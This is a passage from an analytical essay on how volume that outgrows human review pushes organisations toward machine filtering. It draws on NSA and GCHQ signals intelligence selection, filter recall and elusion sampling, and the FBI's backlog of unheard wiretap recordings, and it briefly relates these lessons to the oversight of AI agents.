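# How data that outgrows human review leads to machine filtering, and what this predicts for the oversight of AI agents

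## When there is more to review than people can read

Many organisations have more material than their staff can examine. Intelligence agencies intercept more messages than analysts can read, investigators record more telephone calls than linguists can hear, and military drones send back more video than anyone watches. The same problem arises with social media posts, documents handed over in lawsuits, breast scans, and pull requests (proposed changes to a software project's code, which somebody is supposed to review before they are merged). More recently, it has arisen with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents work fast and in parallel, so one person can set off far more actions than they could read.

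In most of these fields, machines now select at least some of what people look at, and in a few they act on material that no person has seen. Organisations usually explain this by saying there is too much material for people to review. That is often true, but it is partly a result of their own choices, because an agency that collects its own material decides how much to collect, and most organisations decide how many reviewers to pay.

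The economist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information consumes attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon adds that most of the burden falls on the recipient, and that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. In a passage that *Information and Attention* reproduces, he says the crucial design question is therefore how much information the system will allow "to be withheld from the attention of other parts of the system". Simon meant this as advice on saving managers' time, but withholding information is also where the danger lies, because nobody checks what is withheld.

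### Inflow, capacity and coverage

Inflow is the number of items (messages, hours of video, posts, code changes, agent actions) that arrive for review in a given time. Review capacity is the number that the available people can examine properly in that time. Coverage is the share of the inflow that a person examines, and the backlog is the set of items still waiting for human review.

Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive each day and one reviewer can examine 500, at a little under a minute each. Reviewing everything takes 2,000 people. If the inflow then grows by 40% a year and the staff by 5%, coverage shrinks by a quarter each year. It falls to 75% after one year, 56% after two, 42% after three, 32% after four and about 24% after five. By then 5.4 million arrive daily, and the staff has grown to about 2,550 but can examine fewer than 1.3 million items.

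Review load depends on how long each item takes to review as well as on the number of items. A patent application counts as one item whether it has three claims and a ten-page specification or fifty claims and 120 pages. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) multiplies the number of items by the reviewer time each one needs, and compares the result with the reviewer time available. Naito proves that a load growing at a compound rate will eventually overtake any staff that grows by a fixed number each year. If the load grows 30% a year and the staff is otherwise constant, Naito calculates that doubling the staff delays this by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. (In the example above, starting with 4,000 reviewers would keep coverage full for about two years and five months.) The growth rates are assumptions, though, and no real inflow compounds forever.

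Reviewing sometimes keeps pace with submissions. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, counted submissions and reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Submissions rose about twelvefold, from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews rose sixteenfold, and each paper has received about four since 2021. This is partly because, from 2025, the conference required every submission to have an author registered to review, so more submissions also brought more reviewers. Review length and reviewers' stated confidence declined mildly. The average review fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, which was still longer than the 2019 average of 404. Average confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale between 2019 and 2026, with most of the drop occurring by 2023.

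Still, reviewers can keep covering the same share of items while giving each one less attention, and there is evidence that this does harm. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are, on average, less likely to be valid.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes a stronger claim about software. It argues that past some ratio of decisions to review capacity, review stops working rather than getting gradually worse, and approval becomes a ritual. The paper offers no measurements, and the ICLR figures look more like a gradual decline than a sudden failure. Its remark that the log shows the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the change still seems right, so the number of approvals is poor evidence of how many changes were properly reviewed.

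### What an organisation can do about a shortfall

The obvious response is to hire more reviewers. In the example, reviewing everything in the fifth year would take about 10,760 people, more than five times the original staff. That would be expensive but possible for a rich company or a government.

An organisation can also reduce the inflow by collecting less material itself or by limiting what outsiders submit. The preprint server arXiv set such a limit in 2026, capping each submitter at two submissions a month. In Naito's model, such limits work better than hiring because they act on the growth rate. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before the load exceeds what a constant staff can review. Naito confines the argument to fields where anyone may submit. It doesn't cover AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its own caseload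 and extra reviewing effort may keep pace. Whether an organisation controls its inflow also helps in judging any claim that volume left it no choice but to filter by machine.

The organisation can instead accept a backlog. This causes few problems at first, and it suits material that keeps its value, such as an archive, but not warnings. In the fifth year of the example, the backlog would grow by about 4.1 million items a day, and nobody would ever review most of them.

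Reviewers can learn what a whole collection is like by reading a random sample, but a team that samples 24% of the items will find only about 24% of the rare ones that matter. Triage finds more of them by ranking items so that people see the most important first, though they may never reach the rest. Organisations can combine these methods. For research done by AI agents, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes three depths of review: automated checks, human inspection of a random sample plus flagged items, and full human evaluation of high-stakes claims.

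The remaining response is to let machines decide. How much that helps depends on how much of the checking they can do. In one of Gan's illustrations, machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the output gets checked. If the output doubles but people have no more time, the figure drops to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, the volume of output no longer affects the share that gets checked.

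Some writers consider this last response unavoidable. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calls the use of AI in peer review "not optional but existential", arguing that scientific claims multiply while human capacity stays fixed. The conclusion depends on that second premise, which did not hold at ICLR, at least in the number of reviews. Capacity may still reach a limit, since the number of competent reviewers is finite.

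*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a different mechanism. When the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of checking it, firms have a reason to use the work unchecked, and they do not wait for reviewers. On this account, firms can skip review that people could still do, if it costs more than going without. In both accounts a machine ends up making decisions that a person used to make, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether volume forced the change.

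### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a machine a judgment that a person used to make. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation in nearly the same way, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human". This definition fits a little awkwardly where there was always too much for people to review. No staff ever read every message on a large network, so a machine that scans them all extends a judgment that people had made on only a fraction.

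Engineers have long used a ten-level scale that runs from manual control to full autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine may perform each function to a different degree.

| What the machine does | What people still do |
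|---|---|
| Sorts items into categories | Examine every item |
| Ranks items by importance | Work down from the top until time runs out |
| Drops some items | Examine only the remainder |
| Recommends a decision on an item | Approve or reject it before it takes effect |
| Acts unless someone objects in time | Stop some actions |
| Acts and keeps a record | Examine some actions afterwards |
| Acts without review | Respond if harm comes to light |

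Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. This protects less than it appears to when the person has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

The order of the table is approximate. When a machine drops an item, that decision is final, even if the machine's owner calls it a sorting aid. Ranking has the same effect on everything below the point where the readers stop.

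### What a filter finds and what it misses

A filter is an automatic rule or model that passes some items on and drops the rest. Many filters score each item, and flag it or act on it when the score is above a threshold. The base rate is the share of all items that are of the kind sought. Recall is the share of those sought items that the filter finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are of that kind.

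Take the same million items a day, and suppose that 1 in 10,000 matters. A filter has 99% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every hundred items that do not matter. Each day it produces this:

| | Flagged | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Items that matter | 99 | 1 |
| Items that do not | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter's appeal is that about 20 reviewers can read the 10,098 items it flags, whereas reading everything took 2,000. But only about 1% of the flags are correct, so reviewers see roughly a hundred false alarms for every real find, and nobody reviews the one real item the filter missed.

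Precision is low mostly because so few items matter. If 1 item in 100 mattered, the same filter would have a precision of 50%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the filter then misses more of the items that matter. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%. The filter now flags about 1,080 items, which two reviewers can handle, and precision rises to 7%. But it misses 20 items that matter each day instead of one.

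The number of reviewers can end up determining the threshold. If the organisation keeps only 20 reviewers and the inflow grows as before, the flagged items will outgrow what those reviewers can read, just as the full inflow outgrew the 2,000. The cheapest remedy is to raise the threshold until the reviewers can keep up with the flagged items. The filter then misses more, even if nobody decided that this was acceptable.

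Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A reviewer sees a false alarm and wastes a minute on it. A miss leaves no trace in the review system, so the organisation learns of it only if the harm surfaces some other way and someone traces it back. Naito makes a related point about reviewers, that institutions respond to the errors they detect. Suppose 1 item in 100 contains an error and the reviewers of a million items catch 80% of the errors. They find 8,000 and miss 2,000. If the volume doubles and the stretched reviewers catch only 40%, they miss 12,000 but still find 8,000, so a chart of errors found shows no change.

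The remedy is for people to read a discard sample, a random sample of what the filter dropped, to estimate how much it misses. Lawyers call this an elusion test. The law firm Sidley describes one that samples both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had judged irrelevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* explains that the elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

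*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal documents, gives an example. Reviewers read a sample of 1,078 documents from the roughly 100,000 that a search discarded, and find 3 relevant ones. With 95% confidence, the elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is between 0.06% and 0.81%, so the search missed between about 60 and 810 relevant documents. It found about 4,000, so its recall (the share of all relevant documents that it found) is between about 83% and 99%.

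That is a usable answer where about 3 documents in 100 are relevant, but the method nearly breaks down where the base rate is 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, estimating recall by random sampling requires a sample of about 400 divided by the base rate (Darrell, 2018, *Difficulty of Recall Estimation*). Here that means four million items, or four days' entire inflow. A team that read 1,078 discarded items every day would expect to find one miss in about two and a half years. Finding none in 1,078 items would not be reassuring either, because that result is statistically compatible with up to about 2,750 misses a day. A filter that missed that many while finding 99 would have a recall under 4%.

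Even a large sample of the filter's discards can overestimate recall, because it doesn't include items that reviewers wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns against relying on such a sample alone and recommends also sampling the items that people have already reviewed. If the 20 reviewers in the example, tired of false alarms, wrongly dismissed 10 of the 99 real finds, the combined recall of filter and reviewers would be 89%, but a sample of the filter's discards would still indicate 99%.

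## How signals intelligence agencies choose what analysts read

Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and other electronic signals, such as radar. Two of the largest are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Both gather far more than their analysts can read, and since the 1960s the NSA has used computers to select much of what its analysts see.

### From hand sorting to watch lists

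Much of what the public knows about the NSA's early methods comes from the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry of the mid-1970s. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes SHAMROCK, an operation in which the NSA and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from three telegraph companies for almost thirty years. At first, staff sorted the telegrams by hand, looking for certain foreign targets' messages, which had recognisable codes in their headings. The Church Committee (1975) noted at a hearing that selecting telegrams by content was impractical by hand.

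Magnetic tape removed that limit. One of the companies, RCA Global, began storing its messages on tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the NSA could sort them by computer against its watch lists of words, phrases and names. A telegram that merely mentioned a listed person could now reach an analyst. In the later years of the operation, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

The lists also grew. From 1967, other agencies submitted the names of Americans in antiwar and civil rights groups to learn whether foreign governments were influencing them. At their height in early 1973, the lists held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones. The American names led to about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973, but the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for or control of domestic dissidents.

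The computer let the agency search the telegrams by content, which hand sorting had ruled out. The agency went on to use such searches against people whose messages it had not previously picked out. The volume of telegrams did not force this change in any simple sense, because nobody had been selecting them by content and then fallen behind.

Meanwhile, the NSA was commissioning machines for much larger jobs. IBM delivered one called HARVEST in January 1962. According to an NSA history of the agency's computers, its design prioritized handling very large volumes of input over fast calculation. An article carried by i360Gov cites a 1960s efficiency report in which HARVEST scanned more than seven million messages, of about 500 characters each, for 7,000 words and phrases. This took 3 hours and 50 minutes, or about 500 messages a second. One person reading each message in half a minute would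 need about 29 working years.

Some listening posts scanned messages on site. Notes on Univac computers published by the VIP Club, a group of former computer industry employees, describe a machine that scanned unencrypted transmissions for keywords and sounded an alarm when it found one, so that operators could give the message special handling. According to *Interception Capabilities 2000*, a report written for the European Parliament, machines selected the messages in most cases by the end of the 1990s.

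Keywords are a crude filter. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a report by the US National Research Council, gives the example of collecting every web search for "sarin" or "poison gas", which would bring in many people, only a handful of them of any interest. The agencies therefore also use selectors, which are identifiers such as a phone number or an email address. Selectors pick out messages by sender or recipient, so they return fewer irrelevant ones. But an agency must already know the identifier, so it has no selector for a stranger who is planning an attack.

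Selectors can still lead analysts to people the agency doesn't yet know about. In September 2009, NSA staff who were monitoring al-Qaeda members in Pakistan noticed that someone in the United States had contacted one of them. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to bomb the New York subway. The NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013) presents this as a success for targeted collection. The NSA found Zazi because he contacted someone it was already watching.

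### GCHQ's three stages

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of secret documents to journalists, which led to allegations that GCHQ was reading everyone's communications. The parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies investigated and published an unusually detailed account of how GCHQ chooses communications links, filters the messages on them and decides which to open (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2015).

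GCHQ first chooses which internet links to process. Most internet traffic crosses the world in fibre-optic cables, each carrying several channels called bearers. In 2014 the world had about 100,000 bearers, typically running at 10 gigabits a second, which is 108 terabytes a day for one full bearer. GCHQ could tap a small percentage of them but lacked the resources to process all of those, so it ran surveys lasting seconds or minutes to see what each carried, and chose the ones most likely to be useful. Most of the world's traffic therefore never reached the filters that examine individual messages, and sampling what those filters discarded could not reveal relevant messages on the bearers GCHQ did not choose.

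Computers then filter the traffic on the chosen bearers. One major system compares it with a list of selectors belonging to known targets, keeps the matches and automatically discards everything else. GCHQ also collects data about who contacted whom and extracts the part most likely to be useful.

Another system can find people GCHQ does not yet know about, and it runs on far fewer bearers. It applies rules that discard most of the traffic, then runs complex searches on the rest, each combining perhaps three or four criteria. The results appear as a list, like search engine results. Analysts can write additional searches of this kind, but they can open only what is on the list.

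Combining criteria greatly reduces false alarms, as the committee pointed out. It also causes the search to miss more of the messages that matter, which the committee did not discuss. Suppose that 1,000 messages in a billion matter, and that a single criterion matches 90% of those and 1% of the others. It would flag 900 messages that matter and about ten million that do not. If a message must instead meet three such criteria, and the criteria are independent, the false alarms fall to about 1,000, but the search finds only 729 of the messages that matter. An analyst would much prefer the shorter list, but could not tell from it that the search had missed another 171 messages that matter.

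In the last stage, analysts use the information in the list to judge which results look most relevant, and never open the rest. They also have to triage the messages collected with selectors, although every one of those relates to a known target. The committee found that GCHQ did not have the resources to examine all of these messages, and that analysts never looked at the vast majority.

The selectors have already removed the communications of nearly everyone who isn't a target, and what remains still exceeds review capacity, so better filtering would not solve the problem. Other agencies' targeted collection has also produced more than they could review, as when the FBI left wiretap recordings unheard in the 2000s. Most of a target's messages are about ordinary life, so many of the unread ones are probably worthless, but a person or a rule has to determine which ones without anyone reading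 them.

Readers of the published account cannot calculate what share of the collected messages analysts read. The government had the committee black out the number of selectors, the number of messages collected and the percentage that analysts opened. Readers learn only that analysts examined thousands of items a day, not how many thousands. Just Security, a legal and policy website, objected that without the percentages, readers can't tell how much internet traffic the committee regarded as "a fraction".

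The Intelligence and Security Committee treated low coverage as good news because its task was to decide whether GCHQ was conducting blanket surveillance, and an agency that reads very little is not reading everybody's email. Low coverage is less reassuring to someone worried about missed attacks. The committee's opening statement on its *Privacy and Security Inquiry* cites cases in which bulk interception exposed previously unknown plots. Those cases are evidence that the system finds some threats, but they can't be used to estimate its recall, the share of all plots that it finds, because the number it missed is unknown.

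### The NSA's traffic figures

In August 2013, two months after the first stories based on Snowden's documents, the NSA published figures for how much internet traffic it reviews. Citing a technology company, it said the internet carried 1,826 petabytes a day. It said it "touches" about 1.6% of that and selects 0.025% of what it touches for review. It concluded that its analysts look at 0.00004% of the world's traffic, less than one part in a million.

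The multiplication is wrong:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic touched each day | 1,826 petabytes × 1.6% | 29.2 petabytes |
| Traffic selected for review each day | 29.2 petabytes × 0.025% | 7.3 terabytes |
| Share of all traffic selected | 1.6% × 0.025% | 0.0004% |

The correct share is four parts in a million, ten times the published figure. The same mistake affects the NSA's comparison to a basketball court. The agency said that if the court represented the world's communications, its total collection would cover an area smaller than a dime. The traffic selected for review should cover about seven dimes, and the traffic that the NSA touches should cover about seven square metres.

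Even the corrected percentage is hard to interpret, because it measures the share of data, not of conversations. An hour of video might take up a gigabyte, as much as two million messages of 500 characters. If the 7.3 terabytes were all video, about 900 people could watch all 7,300 hours in one eight-hour shift. If they were all short text messages, there would be nearly 15 billion, and reading them in a day would take 29 million analysts, each reading 500. The NSA stated that its analysts "look at" this material, but for text on anything like that scale, selection for review can only mean that a machine has put an item where an analyst could open it.

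Much of the internet's traffic is video and other entertainment that has no intelligence value. An agency that ignored this entertainment could collect a large share of the world's email and still report touching a small percentage of all traffic. The NSA's numbers are not enough to tell whether it did so.

### Whether to collect it all

Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014, defended collecting data on this scale, telling a conference in 2013 that "you need the haystack to find the needle". Some of his staff had doubts. In 2015 The Intercept published about a dozen internal documents from Snowden's collection, many of them columns analysts had written for the agency's intranet.

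"Do We Need a Bigger SIGINT Truck?", from January 2012, describes two people who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether a bigger truck would make them a profit (SIGINT is short for signals intelligence). Its author had spent a day trying to work out which collection of telephone records mattered most, in case storage filled up and something had to be dropped. The author had no way to measure this, and repeated a joke in the agency that the only test was shutting a source off "and seeing if someone screams".

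Other staff described the same difficulty. Two of the documents quote the passage by Herbert Simon about information consuming attention. A deputy director in the signals intelligence directorate said in 2011 that the system held two petabytes at a time and would be receiving a terabyte a second by the end of the year. At that rate, two petabytes would arrive every 33 minutes, so the system would have to discard material almost as fast as it came in. A terabyte a second is about 86 petabytes a day, nearly three times what the NSA said it touched in 2013, though the two figures may measure different things. The US intelligence budget for 2013 included $48.6 million for projects under the heading "Coping with Information Overload".

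None of the documents calls for an abrupt change of course, and some say the agency was adjusting well. But "Cognitive Overflow?" rejects the usual reassurance that better technology would handle the load. The analyst who wrote it had often seen more computing power create more for people to take in.

A GCHQ training presentation in the same collection gives an example. An analyst who gets three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up. If the analyst gets 300 leads, ten of them interesting, "that's probably not much use". An analyst with time for three leads would find the interesting one in the small pile, but picking three at random from the large pile would turn up an interesting one only about a tenth of the time. The larger pile is better only if something can rank the leads at least ten times better than chance. Whether collecting more helps therefore depends on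 how good the ranking is, and the truck column complained that nobody measured such things.

The best argument for collecting more data is that when an agency identifies a new suspect, it can find out whom that person contacted last year only if somebody kept the records. The National Research Council studied whether software could remove the need for bulk collection and concluded that no technique could fully replace it for answering questions about the past once new targets become known. Its committee accepted that more data burdens analysts and may still not contain what they need, but argued that better searching cannot make up for missing data.

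However, the committee said that other sources of information might partly replace bulk collection in some circumstances, and that better profiles of likely targets might make targeted collection more useful. It also noted that even bulk collection is selective, because no agency can collect everything, so its record of the past has gaps. The committee was not asked to decide whether the intelligence was worth the loss of privacy, and it could not identify any metrics that would help someone else decide. The NSA's analyst had made much the same complaint.

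The dissenters and the defenders were partly talking about different tasks. Analysts don't have to look at stored records until they search for a particular name, so a huge archive does little harm to an investigation that already has a suspect. Spotting a threat that nobody has identified is harder, because every new item competes with the others for attention. The Council's conclusion is convincing for investigations of known suspects but gives little reassurance about finding unknown threats.

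Both sides also cite attacks that succeeded. The NSA says it intercepted some conversations between Khalid al-Midhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, and a safe house in Yemen, but had no indication that he was calling from San Diego. The agency offers this as a reason to collect more call records. Snowden pointed to later attackers in France, Canada and Australia who were already under surveillance, and argued that the agencies were watching too many people to understand what they had collected. These few failures cannot settle the matter, because they do not show whether the agencies would have done better with more data or with less.

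### Ending the call-records programme

Under the most contested American programme, which has since ended, US telephone companies gave the NSA records of calls to, from and within the United States. From 2006, the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance ordered them to do so. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number they reasonably suspected of links to a foreign terrorist organisation.

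The NSA said in 2013 that the programme had "played a role" in 12 of 13 terrorism cases connected to the United States. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, and a review group appointed by President Obama both judged that the records were not valuable enough to justify the loss of privacy. The board applied the stricter and more useful test of whether the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and found no such case involving a threat to the United States.

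Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and the bulk programme stopped that November. Telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those connected to an approved number. The National Research Council had expected an arrangement like this to preserve the main benefit, access to call history, but to work less well in practice. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because companies had sent it some it had no authority to receive. It suspended the new programme early in 2019, and the programme's legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The oversight board reported that year that the new programme had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

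SHAMROCK ended in a similar way. The Secretary of Defense stopped it in May 1975, and the NSA's stated reasons were that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown. Having too much to read was not the reason in either case, but both show that an agency can collect less when the material has little value or the political risk becomes too high. The NSA could choose how much it collected, even though it had no control over the growth of the world's communications.

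### Whether a machine scan is an intrusion

It is debatable whether anyone loses privacy when a computer scans and discards a message that no person ever sees. Defenders of bulk interception rely heavily on the fact that people read only a small number of messages. On this view, the computer works like a magnet drawn through a haystack, in the Intelligence and Security Committee's comparison, and does no harm to the people whose messages it discards.

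This argument is most persuasive when the machine discards a message immediately and keeps no trace of it. It is weaker when the agency keeps the material, because others may later find new uses for it. Until 1974, the NSA held files on about 75,000 Americans, which it had created for its foreign intelligence work. The Church Committee found that for at least 13 years, one or more CIA employees worked full-time in those files without NSA supervision. One of them recalled looking up civil rights and antiwar leaders.

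Inferences made by machine can also intrude on privacy. A National Research Council committee considered schemes in which algorithms would analyse all the intercepted data, save the results and delete the original data. Some would merge several intelligence sources into a single annotated map of people's connections. The committee thought these schemes were arguably more intrusive than storing the raw data, because they would build up a picture of many people of no intelligence interest.

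In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case that campaign groups and journalists brought after Snowden's leak. The court divided bulk interception into stages: intercepting and initially retaining communications, applying selectors to them, having analysts examine the selected material, and keeping and sharing the results. It held that the right to privacy applies at every stage, including those that only machines carry out. However, it did not consider intercepting communications and immediately discarding them a particularly significant interference with privacy. In its view, the interference grows as the process continues, and safeguards are most needed when an analyst examines the content of communications or information about a particular person.

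The court accepted that states may use bulk interception, but found that the British rules of the time violated the right to privacy. A government minister had approved the warrants, but the court required approval from someone independent of the executive. Warrant applications did not have to state the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use, and staff could use selectors linked to identifiable individuals without prior internal authorisation. These last two faults concern the filter, so the court was in effect asking for humans to approve the filter's instructions, since nobody could approve each of its decisions. Such approval protects people whom the filter might wrongly pick out, though it does not detect messages that the filter wrongly misses.

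### Newer AI models

By 2026, NSA officials were speaking openly about using the latest AI models. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, 2026). He added that the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades, and that the difference now was what the models could do. In September, David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that "volume has always been a problem" and told a conference that the agency was looking at how to use AI to "triage so much more", according to Defense One.

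Language models could change filtering more than faster computers would. Selectors match identifiers and watch lists match words, but a language model can assess what a whole message means, which until now has been the analyst's job. In 2015 the National Research Council suggested that the NSA might never automatically analyse more than a tiny part of global communications, even as computing became cheaper. Cheaper and more capable models may raise that limit. If they do, machines could assess many of the messages from known targets that nobody has time to open, while the share that people read would stay the same.

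Officials say that people will remain in charge. Kosiba said the aim was to help analysts, not replace them, because a model cannot replace their "creative thought process". In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, he also said that NSA staff give the final approval that AI systems comply with laws and regulations. That approval covers a system's legality, and an analyst can still judge only the messages that the system puts forward.

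## The FBI's unheard wiretap recordings, 2001 to 2009

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also collected more than its staff could review, but it relied on people, unlike the NSA and GCHQ, which had long used machines. In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its stated aim was to review all the foreign-language intelligence it collected. It hired hundreds of linguists, but roughly a quarter of the recordings still went unheard.

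Most of the recordings came from wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs the wiretapping of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. The FBI made them for counterterrorism and counterintelligence (catching foreign spies). Each wiretap had a particular target, so the recordings were not the random communications that selectors filter out of bulk interception.

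### Why linguists had to listen first

According to the FBI, nearly all the intelligence from these wiretaps was in a language other than English. An agent who did not speak the language could not tell whether a call mattered, so a linguist had to listen first and decide whether to pass it on. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General called linguists "the first line of analysis" in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004). Linguists also needed cultural knowledge, because people who suspected a wiretap spoke in code or hints.

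The linguists acted as a human filter. In 2004 the Inspector General's office, which audits the FBI, found that the bureau's quality checks needed to cover recordings that linguists had judged irrelevant. The FBI changed its rules that December. According to the office's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), reviewers now had to check randomly selected material marked "Not Pertinent", which meant sampling what the linguists had discarded. The auditors finished their fieldwork too early to test whether reviewers were following the new rule.

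These checks took time from the same scarce linguists. At the four offices the auditors visited in 2004, reviewers had checked the work of only 151 of 258 experienced linguists, and rated 17 of them unsatisfactory. Supervisors said they supported the checks but often could not spare linguists to carry them out.

### Counting the backlog

The FBI did not keep a reliable total of its unheard recordings. Every quarter, field offices compiled by hand the hours they had collected and reviewed in each language, and headquarters typed the results into a spreadsheet. The auditors calculated the backlog from these reports but did not verify the underlying data, which the FBI agreed was imprecise.

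The three audits, published in 2004, 2005 and 2009, cover overlapping periods:

| Audit | Recordings made | Hours collected | Hours unheard | Share unheard | Extra full-time linguists needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | October 2001 to December 2003 | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% | about 220 |
| 2005 | October 2001 to March 2005 | 2,589,918 | 707,742 | 27% | about 200 |
| 2009 | October 2002 to September 2008 | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 25% | about 200 |

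The last column applies the FBI's planning standard, that one full-time linguist can review 1,000 hours of audio a year, to the average number of hours left unheard each year. The 2004 audit also includes a slightly lower figure from the FBI, that nearly 24% of the wiretaps then running were not being monitored. This figure is a share of active wiretaps, whereas the table counts recorded hours.

The Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010) gives separate periods for the FBI's unreviewed audio and electronic files, which press summaries of the 2009 audit often combine. The unheard quarter of the audio dates from fiscal years 2003 to 2008, which began in October 2002. The FBI also left 14.2 million of 46 million electronic files unreviewed, all from fiscal years 2006 to 2008. According to its own data, it reviewed every page of text it collected over those same three years.

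The backlog persisted even though the FBI had many more linguists. Their number rose by 37%, from 883 in 2001 to 1,214 in April 2004, and the number working in Arabic tripled from 70 to 216. But audio collection in the main counterterrorism and counterintelligence languages grew by 54% between the fiscal years 2001 and 2003. The language programme's budget, which excluded the salaries of staff linguists, rose from $21.5 million in 2001 to $66.1 million in 2004 (the final figure in the 2005 audit). More than half of the 2004 budget came from a supplementary grant, and the budget fell to $36.2 million the next year.

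On paper, the FBI had enough linguists to review its recordings. The recordings covered by the 2004 audit amounted to about 745,000 hours a year, which is work for 745 full-time linguists. But about two-thirds of the linguists were contractors, and those working on counterterrorism and counterintelligence averaged 29 hours a week. Linguists also worked on criminal cases, interviews and trials, and a Russian speaker could not help with a backlog in Pashto.

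A shortfall of 200 linguists is small for a national police force. In 2005 the FBI spent about $28.8 million on pay and benefits for 406 staff linguists, so 200 more would have cost about $14 million a year. The FBI said it had hired as fast as its earmarked funding allowed, but its hiring process was also slow. More than 20,000 people applied within a month of a public appeal in September 2001. Over 90% of the contract applicants it processed failed the language tests, security interview, polygraph or background check. Those who passed waited about 13 months in 2004, 16 in 2005 and 19 by the time of the 2009 audit. A firm that studied the process for the FBI found that applications sat idle for over 70% of the processing time.

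By September 2008 the FBI had 1,298 linguists, 40 fewer than in March 2005, and that year it met its hiring target in only 2 of 14 critical languages. The volume of recordings was a burden, but the FBI could have heard far more of them if it had hired faster.

### The 12-hour rule

In July 2002 the FBI's deputy director emailed the heads of the field offices, requiring linguists to review all material from Al Qaeda cases within 12 hours. The director expected them to listen to other counterterrorism recordings within 24 hours.

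Offices without enough linguists forwarded their recordings to a translation centre at headquarters, and many arrived too late for anyone to meet the rule. In April 2004 the centre received 1,382 recordings from Al Qaeda cases. Of these, 36% took more than 12 hours to arrive, and 149 took more than 15 days. At one field office, nobody was checking whether the forwarding software worked, and the auditors found unheard counterterrorism recordings more than two weeks old still on the office's system.

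Linguists also lacked the information they needed to decide which recordings to listen to first. By June 2004 the FBI's Counterterrorism Division had not told the language programme how important each case was, and the programme did not have a complete list of Al Qaeda cases. At the offices they tested, the auditors found that linguists had not been translating less important material while Al Qaeda recordings waited.

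A year later, senior officials told the auditors that the 12-hour rule no longer applied to every Al Qaeda case. The deputy director called the original goal unreasonable because there were too few linguists and some Al Qaeda cases mattered less than others. The FBI now aimed to "triage" its material, reviewing the most important within 12 hours, whatever the case. The deputy director thought 24 hours was more realistic for "high priority" cases, though the FBI had not yet formally issued that target. When the auditors tested eight offices over three days in April 2005, three missed the 24-hour target.

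There was a good case for relaxing the rule, since treating every Al Qaeda case as equally urgent did not help linguists choose between them. But the FBI also relaxed it because the bureau could not comply, much as an organisation with too few reviewers might raise a filter's threshold until they can keep up.

### How a backlog works as a filter

A recording that nobody hears contributes as little to an investigation as one that a machine has discarded. A backlog is therefore also a filter, though an unplanned one, and which recordings go unheard may have little to do with their contents.

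The delays of April 2004 are an example. The public version of the audit gives separate figures for four languages, whose names it blacks out. In one language, 99% of the Al Qaeda recordings reached headquarters within 12 hours. In two others, 44% and 15% did, and in the fourth, none of the 47 recordings did. How soon headquarters could hear a suspect therefore varied widely with the language, or perhaps with the office that made the recording.

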